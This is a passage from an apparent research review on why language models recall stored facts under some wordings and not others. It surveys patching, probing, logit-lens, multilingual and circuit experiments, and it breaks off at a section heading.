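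This could explain why first-stage training did so little for "X's capital is" and "X capital:". Jang and colleagues point out instead that neither prompt shares a pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage wording. A new first stage with sentences such as "A's capital is B" would help test this. If it made the possessive prompt work for X, the model would have lacked only access to the stored fact. If it didn't, the way the model stored X's capital would depend on the sentence it learned from, as the second view holds.

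The possessive is also the more ordinary paraphrase. Most of the prompts that ended in "is" already worked without the five wordings, and one got worse with them. The experiment therefore explains failures after a colon much better than it explains the failures in ParaRel, whose patterns differ in vocabulary and syntax.

### Replacing the state before the answer

If the end of the prompt determines whether retrieval succeeds, the cause should be in the context state. Jang and colleagues ran the statement-only copy on the list prompt and replaced its context state at layer 4 (of 24) with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list prompt's context state into the statement reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither inserting random vectors of the same length nor replacing the state at the country's name restored any accuracy.

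A state taken from a prompt about the same country might already contain the answer. To rule this out, the researchers took the replacement from a statement about another country, and the model still produced the capital of the country named in the list prompt in 95.1% of cases. A state from a prompt about a currency worked in 94.6% of cases, and a state from a prompt about a population worked in 92.8%. These states can't have contained the answer, so the model must have retrieved the capital from its weights.

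Much of the effect comes from replacing a colon with "is". At the input to the first layer, swapping the context state does only that. At layer 4, a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%, although that prompt mentions no country. By layer 6, the weather state restored only 1.8%, compared with 70% to 78% for states from prompts about countries, so by then the state must also contain something about the request. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, the weather state worked at every layer tested.

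The researchers then looked for a single direction that would have the same effect. They started from the average difference between the two context states at layer 4:

r = mean(h_statement) − mean(h_list)

They also computed the difference between the context states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", which says nothing about capitals, and scaled it to a length of 1 to get a direction u. Adding u to the list prompt's context state, at the length of r, gives:

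h′ = h + |r| u

This raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0.0% to 92.1%, and on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 98.3%. A direction from the experiments on capitals worked almost as well for people's birth years (96.9%) as one from birth years (97.1%). When the researchers removed u from r and rescaled the remainder to r's original length, it restored only 1.0%. But u and r point in nearly the same direction, so removing u takes away most of r. A fairer comparison is to remove random directions that are as close to r as u is, which restored 15.1% on average.

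The model behaves much like the neuron in the example, since a change unrelated to any particular fact makes many facts retrievable. But the second view can describe this result too. Perhaps the statement-only copy has a store for statements and an empty one for lists, and adding u turns a list prompt into something like a statement. When only one wording has ever worked, there is no difference between one store that the other wording can't reach and a separate store for each wording, one of them empty. The views differ when both wordings work, so the copy trained on five wordings provides better evidence than the interventions.

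Models that have seen more text may not need the intervention. After statement-only training, Qwen2.5-1.5B already retrieved 60.3% of the facts from the list prompt. Moving its context state from the statement towards the list prompt only reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 55.0%, so it seems to have other ways to retrieve them. No model in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues expect the effect to depend on model size, pretraining and instruction tuning, and say that the context state doesn't explain every failure of recall.

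### Changing the state while the model learns

In another experiment, the researchers changed the context state only during training. They computed the average difference between the context states of a list, key-value or question prompt and those of a statement. While the statement-only copy learned the new facts, they added one of these differences, or none, just before the answer in each sentence. The sentences themselves stayed the same. After training they stopped the intervention and tested the model normally with "The capital of X:" (or the corresponding prompt for birth years). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

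| Model and facts | No change | Random change | Change towards other wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

The researchers never used the difference for the test prompt. But two of the prompts they did use also end in "of X:", so the test prompt's context state was probably close to states that occurred in the model's training.

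The experiment makes storage and access harder to separate. The model trained on the same sentences with and without the change, but its weights ended up different, so the state in which it learns a fact affects which prompts retrieve that fact later. It may have stored each new fact in a form that more context states match, or it may have learned a general way to answer after a colon. The first-stage facts could distinguish these possibilities, because the model learned them without the change. If "The capital of A:" also began to retrieve the correct answer, the model would have learned the general method.

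### Why varied training text makes facts retrievable

Jang and colleagues added facts to models that had already been trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they controlled all the training text. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had been trained on every biography and had learned how the questions work, so they should be able to answer if they can retrieve facts from biographies.

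With one biography per person, it mostly couldn't. It had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Most of its success was on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Enlarging the model to 682 million parameters and showing it each biography 1,350 times didn't solve the problem. Varying the biographies did:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
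| --- | --- |
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, reworded, with sentences in the same order | 41 |
| Five, the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the model's last layer, at several positions in the biography, to see where the information was stored. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was nearly perfect from the first position tested, before the text had mentioned any of the six attributes. A second probe received only the person's name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy in answering questions.

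A model that always reads the sentences in the same order can predict the employer from everything before it:

P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study)

A question about the employer supplies only the name, so the model needs:

P(employer | name)

When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has only the name to predict it from. This trains the model to connect the employer directly to the person.

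The model doesn't need varied text about a person to retrieve facts about them. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Its accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people hadn't changed. Probing showed that the attributes of people with a single biography were now more directly connected to their names. This resembles the transfer between facts that Jang and colleagues found, but adding the celebrities changed how the model stored the other biographies as well as how it answered questions. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect.

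The researchers also trained a model with two-way attention, like BERT's, to fill in missing words. Even when trained on varied biographies, it mostly failed to answer the questions unless the answer was a single word or a set of independent words, such as a date. A missing word is often easiest to predict from its neighbours, so the model could learn that "Bellevue" goes with "WA" without connecting either to the person. Some of the inconsistency that Elazar and colleagues measured may have a similar cause, since they tested models trained this way.

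### Mixing questions with biographies

Showing a model questions early can make up for a lack of variety in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on both questions and one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about people it had seen no questions about. The model first learned the answers to the training questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

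Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked for the reason inside Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned one copy on biographies of 10,000 invented people mixed with questions about half of them, and another on the biographies first and the questions second. The mixed model correctly answered 74.7% of questions about the other half, and the two-stage model 35.9%. The two-stage model's accuracy fell from 78.9% for birth dates, which came first in every biography, to 16.4% for employers, which came fifth. The mixed model's fell only from 89.0% to 64.8%.

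The researchers trained a linear probe W_Q to read the answer from hidden states for questions, and then applied it to hidden states for biographies. If both kinds of text produce compatible states, the probe should do about as well on each, so this difference should be small:

Δ = |accuracy of W_Q on questions − accuracy of W_Q on biographies|

When the probe read from a full biography, the difference for a person's job, the fourth attribute, was much larger in the two-stage model than in the mixed one. When the researchers replaced the biography with the single sentence about the job, the difference fell below 10 percentage points in both models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length of the text before the attribute causes more of the mismatch than the switch from statement to question. That fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which the earlier sentences become part of what the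 model needs to retrieve the attribute.

However, a difference between two accuracies is also small when both are low. The two-stage model answered only 19.1% of the questions about jobs, so its states for the question and the short sentence may be similar mainly because both contain little information about the job. The paper has not been peer reviewed. An earlier version, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), reports that biographies and questions update a larger set of shared parameters in mixed training, which would favour a common store.

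### Whether large models fail to recall facts they have stored

None of these experiments shows how often models trained on ordinary text store facts that they then fail to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues tried to estimate this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They could not inspect the weights of models such as GPT-5, so they defined storage by behaviour. For each question q they collected eight answers and calculated the share of gradable answers that were correct:

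g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model counts as having "encoded" a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. Both tasks include the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question placed after the text. A model "knows" the fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four questions asked without that text. Two of these ask for the original answer, and two reverse the direction. For example, one question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and its reverse asks which band the bassist formed with them.

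By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and even with reasoning they failed on 11% to 12%. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

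The gap between rare and popular facts also came mostly from recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but not when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have stored the connection but have trouble producing the answer.

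Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Their eight answers also became more consistent, so reasoning did more than widen the range of guesses. Writing down related information may bring the prompt closer to the text the model learned the fact from, though reasoning could also help the model work out the answer from other facts.

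The definitions make some gap between encoded and known facts almost inevitable. A fact counts as encoded if it passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose the tests are independent and a fact has an even chance of passing each one, whatever the prompt. It will count as encoded with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 and as known with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. About 70% of the time it will count as encoded but not known, although no prompt gives better access than any other. Even with a 92% chance of passing each of the four questions that test whether a fact is known, a model would miss at least one for 28% of facts.

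A weakly stored fact could also need 100 words of context before the model can produce it. Rare facts are the most likely to be stored weakly, so differences in storage strength could explain part of the gap between rare and popular facts. These differences could also explain why reasoning helps more with encoded facts, which are probably stored more strongly on average.

The results also don't show much about paraphrase. Two of the four questions reverse the direction, and phrasing had no significant effect overall. The results suggest that a short question often fails to retrieve a fact that a long passage can retrieve, but two short questions with the same meaning may still retrieve it equally well.

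### When "stored but out of reach" is a testable claim

If a fact counts as stored whenever some prompt brings it out, the third view risks being true by definition. BERT-large would count as having stored Adriaan Pauw's birthplace but lacking access to it through "is native to", even if it had really used separate stores or made a lucky guess. The definition therefore can't help us choose between these explanations. Without limits on the prompt, a researcher could also add hints until the model produced almost anything.

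Calderon and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by fixing the prompts in advance and choosing facts that are hard to guess. Their categories are useful for describing behaviour, but we would need other evidence to conclude that an "encoded" fact is stored in a particular way inside the model. One check would be to test a model on facts from after its training data ends. If it completed passages about them correctly, the surrounding text would be giving away some of the answers.

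The view becomes testable when it predicts that a change unrelated to a fact will let the model retrieve that fact. Researchers would have to choose the change using other facts, make sure it contains nothing about the answer, and confirm that it doesn't help with facts the model never learned. Adding the direction u in Jang and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting these conditions, and the invented capitals make lucky guesses very unlikely.

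This prediction failed for Allen-Zhu and Li's model, which had memorized the only biography it was given of each person. After training on questions about 50,000 of these people, it still couldn't answer most questions about the rest. The model seems to have stored text that contains each fact, in a form that doesn't connect the fact to the person. No result could contradict the claim that the facts were there and some other change would have brought them out, unless the claim limits which changes count.

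Jang and colleagues' models could also help check the evidence for separate storage. In the copy trained on five wordings, answers to the list prompt and the statement must rely on the same learning, because the model was trained on each new fact only as a statement. Researchers could run the mask search on these two prompts, as Elhelo and colleagues did on formats. If it found a separate mask for each prompt, separate masks in an ordinary model would not show that the model had stored the fact twice. If it found no separate masks here but did find them across formats in ordinary models, the case for separate storage would be considerably stronger.

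## At what depth two wordings of one question come apart

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another. The layer at which the two runs begin to favour different answers is evidence about why the answers differ.

If both wordings use the same stored fact and only its expression is unstable, the model should retrieve Canberra in the middle layers in both runs, then lose it in later layers in the run that fails. The best evidence for this would be runs where the right answer ranks first in the middle layers but the final answer is wrong.

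If the model can't retrieve the fact from the failing wording, the right answer should not rank first at any layer in that run, because the context state was already unsuitable when the attention heads should have extracted the answer. The same should be true if the model stores the fact separately for each wording, since the store for the failing wording is empty or wrong. But only separate storage predicts that when both wordings work, the answer will come from different heads and neurons, with the difference beginning in early layers.

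Similar hidden states alone can't show whether the model retrieves a fact from the same place for both wordings, because separate stores can add the same vector. If both runs favour the right answer in the middle layers, the model has retrieved it both times, but possibly from different places.

### Wrong answers followed through the layers

Yu and colleagues, who trained a model to write misleading paraphrases, followed a few of the resulting failures through the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B. At each layer ℓ they used the logit lens to compare the first token of the right answer with the first token of the wrong answer that the model gave to the paraphrase:

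D(ℓ) = log p_ℓ(right) − log p_ℓ(wrong)

The model correctly answered "Greek" to one question, but answered "film" and "English" to two paraphrases of it. For another question, a paraphrase changed the answer from "Spanish", which was correct, to "unknown". In these cases D differed little between the original and the paraphrase in the early and middle layers. In the later layers it moved towards the right answer for the original and towards the wrong one for the paraphrase. Yu and colleagues suggest that such failures involve a late shift in preference, not a complete breakdown of the early representations. They describe this as diagnostic evidence, not causal proof.

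The other two views predict almost the same pattern. The researchers chose cases in which the model answered the original question correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, and they took the wrong token from its answer to the paraphrase. At the last layer, D must therefore favour the right answer for the original and the wrong one for the paraphrase. The logit lens reveals almost nothing in the first layers, so the two values of D start close together and must separate somewhere in between.

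The size of D before the two wordings separate would be more informative. Suppose that at layer 24 the right answer leads by 3.0 for the original and by 2.8 for the paraphrase. Both runs have retrieved the answer, and the paraphrase run loses it later. If the leads are instead 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is still 0.2, but the answer is barely readable in either run, and the paraphrase run may never retrieve it. In the published cases, the model's preference on the original question developed mainly in the later layers, which is closer to the second situation. A few selected examples can't show how common either situation is.

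Yu and colleagues made another measurement at layer 18, on many more paraphrases. They compared the final hidden states for the original and the paraphrase, first for the questions alone and then for each question followed by the model's answer. Including the answers moved failing paraphrases further from the original. But a failing paraphrase comes with a different answer, and the different words at the end would be enough to separate the final states.

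### When the model certainly has both answers

*Memory vs. Context?* is a useful check on the logit lens. Each prompt contradicts what the model has learned, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and ends with a question about the same fact. The researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured the city in the prompt over the memorized one, averaging over 500 prompts in each condition. In every model family they tested, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network.

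"London" is in the prompt from the beginning, so the model may have the answer even when the logit lens shows no early preference. The answer may not have reached the last position yet, or it may be there in a form the lens can't read. Late separation is therefore normal with this tool, and the curves from Qwen2.5-3B would probably look similar whatever caused the failures.

The same study tested five wordings of the question on 31 models, with 2,000 prompts for each combination, to measure how much the wording affects which answer wins. In Qwen3-14B, the memorized capital won in 0.0% of cases after a question marked "Q:", in 71.0% after "The capital of Poland is", and in 95.0% after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-percentage-point range was the largest in the study. The range was between 7 and 16 points in GPT-2 models, and grew from 23 points in the smallest Pythia model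 to 90 in the largest.

A researcher who used only the question format might conclude that Qwen3-14B had learned hardly any capitals. The other wordings show that it had learned them, so a model's behaviour can change greatly without any difference in what it has stored. But the wordings aren't all paraphrases. One changes the format, and "Of course" suggests that the speaker is stating something well known. The logit-lens comparison also varied whether unrelated text separated the false statement from the question and whether that statement contained "not". It doesn't show at which layer "Of course" takes effect.

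### Translation as the extreme rewording

Translation replaces nearly every token, so if two languages still produce similar states in the middle layers, shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, in seven, using 2,619 facts. Every prompt was a question followed by "The answer is:" in the same language. The facts Llama 2 got right in English and in Spanish overlapped by 89%, compared with 62% for English and Chinese.

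The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the context states between prompts in different languages. The two prompts asked for the same fact, for the same relation with different subjects (the capitals of Canada and Spain), or for different relations and subjects. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, similarity fell around layer 9 when the relations differed and from about layer 12 when only the subjects differed. When both prompts asked for the same fact, similarity peaked at about 0.8 and stayed high until it fell from layer 28.

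The states stay close across languages and separate when the fact changes, so these comparisons provide a control that similarity measurements often lack. The high similarity in the earliest layers means little, since most of Llama 2's prompts ended with a colon.

The logit lens gave a matching result. From about layer 12, the right answer rose in the token ranking, both in the prompt's language and in English. After layer 28, the English form fell back while the form in the prompt's language kept rising. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the same two changes came at layers 15 and 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer in a "concept space" largely independent of the prompt's language, then convert it to that language in the last layers.

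They then examined questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The right answer again rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. For example, Llama 2 gave The Hague as the capital of the Netherlands in Spanish, and Berlin rather than Bonn as the capital of West Germany in Chinese. In the individual examples they examined, the English form of the right answer often ranked first among all tokens before the final layers, which is good evidence that the model had retrieved the fact but then failed to output it.

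The averages over all errors are less convincing because they track the right answer in both English and the prompt's language, but the wrong answer only in the prompt's language. Llama 2's middle layers favour English words, so "Amsterdam" could outrank the Spanish "La Haya" in those layers even if "The Hague" outranked both. This objection doesn't apply to the examples in which the right English word ranked first.

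### Skipping the last layers

If the last layers spoil some answers, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues approximated the layers after layer 30 in Llama 2, and after layer 21 in BLOOM, with a linear map, much as Hernandez and colleagues did for relations. They fitted one map for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

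| Model | All languages, original | All languages, shortcut | English, original | English, shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.5 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 58.2 |

Fine-tuning on the same number of facts raised Llama 2's average only to 72.3% and reduced BLOOM's to 31.7%. The shortcut's net gain equals about 15% of the original errors in each model. Many of the other errors may concern facts the models never learned, and the method skips only the last few layers, so this figure isn't an upper limit on how many answers the models lose in late layers.

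BLOOM's gain in English is the most relevant result for paraphrase. It was slightly larger than the gain in any other language, even though an English question requires no conversion to another language. The last layers therefore seem to make some answers wrong for reasons unrelated to translation.

The shortcut may also help simply by making the output more like a typical answer, because the researchers fitted it only to correct answers. BLOOM's largest gain, from 19% to 56%, was on continents, where there are very few possible answers. The researchers also tuned its scaling constant for each language to maximize accuracy, and they tested the shortcut on the whole dataset, including the facts used to fit it. The true gains are therefore probably somewhat smaller.

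### Agreement without a shared source

A model could produce similar middle-layer states for two wordings even if it stored the fact separately for each. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested whether different languages draw on the same stored fact. They took a fact the model knew, such as Alan Turing's birthplace, and edited the model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language. If the model used the same stored fact in another language, it should give the false answer there too.

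Their dataset contains about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three paraphrases for each relation in every language. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters and edited 500 known facts per language. For languages A and B, they compared two percentages:

- Consistency: of the facts the model knows in A, how many it also knows in B.
- Sharing: of the successful edits in A, how many also produce the false answer in B.

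In BLOOM-7B, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged 8.4%. In Mistral, between languages with the same script, consistency was 54.7% and sharing was 37.6%. The main results come from one editing method, but results from the different methods correlated strongly (0.87).

Even if a fact were completely shared, an edit to it wouldn't always carry over to language B, because the model often fails in B before any edit. If the model could express the new answer in B as often as the old one, sharing would equal consistency for such facts. By this rough measure, sharing reached about 70% of its expected level in Mistral between languages with the same script, but less than a quarter in BLOOM between languages with different scripts. Most of the models' agreement across scripts therefore doesn't seem to depend on the part of the model that the edit changed.

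One possible reason script matters is that information about a subject builds up at the last token of its name. An edit tied to the state at that token should therefore carry over most easily to languages that write the name the same way. "Alan Turing", for example, is spelled the same in English and Spanish but consists of entirely different tokens in Hebrew. There were exceptions, such as in BLOOM, where 28% of edits made in Italian carried over to Hindi.

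The test may also underestimate sharing. An edit counts as carried over only if the model produces the exact false answer in the second language. The test would therefore count a shared fact as separate if the last layers failed to convert the new answer into that language. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes happens. Measuring how often the old answer disappears would help distinguish these failures from facts that are stored separately. Ifergan and colleagues also point out that their edits mainly change the middle layers and could miss connections between languages elsewhere.

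### How far translation informs paraphrase

Two English paraphrases usually contain the same name and many of the same words, so if English and Chinese questions produce similar states in the middle layers, paraphrases in one language probably do too. A pair of paraphrases is also more like two languages that share a script than two that don't, so Ifergan and colleagues' low figures across scripts give little reason to expect a separate store for each paraphrase.

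The failures near the end of the model are harder to generalize from translation to rewording within English. A model that must answer in Spanish has to find the Spanish name for the answer, a step that doesn't exist when both paraphrases are in English. The shortcut's gains in English show that late errors also occur without translation, but they don't show that rewording causes them.

Wang and colleagues' dataset would make a direct test fairly easy. It has five wordings for each relation in every language, such as "Where is Canada's capital located?" and "Which city serves as the capital of Canada?" The English wordings all end in "The answer is:", so differences in the last token would not affect the comparison. Researchers could repeat the three similarity conditions between English wordings, then track the right and wrong answers through the layers when the model answers only one wording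 correctly.

### Circuits for different prompt templates

Researchers use circuit discovery to try to find where in a model an answer comes from. A circuit is a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the connections between them, that can account for the model's behaviour on a task. If a model retrieved a fact from a different store for each of two wordings, the circuits for those wordings should differ well before the last layers.

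Some researchers have found large differences between templates for the same task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found more mixed results on a task in which two names appear in different orders. Some attention heads carried the same signals in both templates. Other signals were similar but carried by different heads, and one head with the same general role in both templates received quite different inputs.

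Different circuits may still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that changing the order of the names also changes the structure of the task, and that earlier comparisons of this kind did not test whether a circuit from one template works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such tests on variants of the same task, with successful transfer in fewer than half of the pairs. The median overlap in connections was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both, so overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could replace another.

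Other results show much more sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads that represent the task itself. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the circuits a model uses to rate text before and after the instructions are reworded. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, these circuits overlapped by 74.9%. For comparison, circuits traced from two halves of the data with identical wording overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than using different examples did. Renaming the labels in the prompt, which also barely changes the meaning, reduced the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points.

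These studies compare circuits for whole tasks, so they can't show whether two wordings use the same stored fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied individual facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but they didn't compare paraphrases. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a set of layers sufficient to process her name. They filled the layers outside that set with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and checked that the model still answered "German".

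For most facts, several layers were necessary, but they didn't have to be consecutive, and the process ended in the early or middle layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that was enough to produce the answer. The wording was the same throughout, so a model can retrieve one fact through different layers from a single prompt. Finding different layers for two paraphrases would therefore not prove that the model stores the fact separately for each. The model can use the alternative layers when researchers intervene, but it may not use them in normal runs.

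### Patching between paraphrases

Activation patching could test the three views more directly, but no published experiment seems to apply it to ordinary paraphrases of a factual question. Jang and colleagues came close by swapping the context state, but they used invented facts and prompts with different endings. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) patches between formats of a multiple-choice question, such as different sets of answer letters. The model must answer both versions correctly, and the two answers must differ, because otherwise a successful patch would not change the output.

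Two paraphrases have the same correct answer, so the experiment needs facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches between two runs of the same logic problem, offers a suitable measure. Let M be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The share of the failure that a patch repairs is:

R = (M_patched − M_failing) / (M_working − M_failing)

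If M is 4 in the working run, −2 in the failing run and 1 after the patch, R is 0.5. The experiment should leave out the last layer, because patching the context state there is uninformative.

Even before the last layer, a state from the working run may already contain the answer, so the experiment also needs patches that can't supply it:

| What researchers copy into the failing run | What it would mean if the right answer returned |
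| --- | --- |
| Context state from the working wording, same fact | A repair is possible at that layer, but the state may have supplied the answer |
| Middle-layer context state from the working wording, different subject | The failing wording had not produced a state that could retrieve the fact |
| Average outputs of the last few layers in the working wording, over many other facts | The failing run had retrieved the answer and lost it late |
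| Random change of the same size, or a state from another failing wording | Almost any disturbance can change the answer |

A state taken from a question about a different subject might retrieve a fact that both wordings share, or it might activate a separate store for the wording the model answers correctly. To tell which, researchers would also need pairs of wordings that the model answers correctly both ways. At each depth, they could switch off the parts of the model that matter most for one wording and measure how much accuracy drops on the other.

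Both wordings should end in the same words, so that the patch doesn't merely replace a colon with "is". If both also begin with the subject's name, patching the states at that name should change nothing, which is a simple check on the code. Researchers should also patch several layers together, because patching one at a time can miss a cause that is spread across many. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches in StableLM-2 1.6B repaired the answer almost completely at every layer, so they gave no information about depth.

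When a fact has two nearly equal candidate answers, a tiny effect can look like a complete repair. If M is 0.1 in the working run and −0.1 in the failing one, for example, the effect is divided by only 0.2. Researchers should therefore report these cases separately from those in which each answer wins by a wide margin.

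## What it shows when truth probes fail on reworded statements

A truth probe tests recognition, whereas most of the experiments so far tested recall. The model processes a complete statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probe predicts from one of the model's hidden states whether the statement is true.

Azaria and Mitchell proposed probes of this kind in 2023. According to *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), Azaria and Mitchell argued that estimates from hidden states should depend less on how a claim is phrased. Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes failed even on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that tracks truth should reverse its output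 when a statement is negated. If it doesn't, it may be tracking something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

Most of the results below are AUC values. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe separates the statements but with the labels reversed.

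### Testing the probe or testing the hidden states

A probe trained on one wording may fail on another only because it learned a poor direction, as in the two-dimensional example. Training a new probe on the second wording tests whether truth can still be read from the hidden states for that wording.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on different datasets. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, and applied them to HaluEval, where each item includes a passage of text. The AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, along a direction almost at right angles to the first (a cosine of 0.08). The hidden states contained nearly all the information needed, but the old probe used the wrong direction. These datasets differ in much more than wording, so we can infer little from this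 result about how large the gap would be for paraphrases.

The two-dimensional example also showed the limits of retraining. A retrained probe can succeed even if the model represents the fact differently in each wording, so its success is not evidence of a shared representation. If it fails, we learn only that this type of classifier could not separate true from false statements at that layer and position.

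### Retraining on altered statements

Haller and colleagues chose retraining to test the model's representations rather than the probe. They studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. One contains simple true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU (a large set of exam questions), contain questions, so the researchers joined each question to a right or wrong answer.

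They altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: between one and five random changes to the characters.
- Punctuation noise: stray symbols every 25 characters, rising in steps to every 5.
- Inverted word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*.
- Machine translation into French and Spanish.
- Negation, which reverses the truth value, so they reversed the labels too.

For each altered version they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token. They also used a method that needs no probe, called P(True). It shows the model six worked examples, asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and compares the probabilities of the two letters:

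P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The researchers expected truth to become harder to read as the text became less like the training data. Most developers don't publish their training data, so they used perplexity as a substitute. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, ..., uᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Unfamiliar text gets lower probabilities and therefore a higher perplexity.

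On the simple statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B before any alteration. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose. To summarize the fall, the researchers fitted a line to the AUC and average perplexity of the different versions and reported its slope, which is negative when unfamiliar text is harder to classify. These are slopes for the neural-network probe, with standard errors:

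| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.75 ± 0.17 | −0.73 ± 0.15 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
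| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on a statement's surface form. The fall in probe performance seems real, at least for the Llama and OLMo models. P(True), which doesn't depend on training a classifier, fell as well (with a slope of −0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements). So the alterations also made the model's own verdicts worse.

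### What the slopes can and can't show

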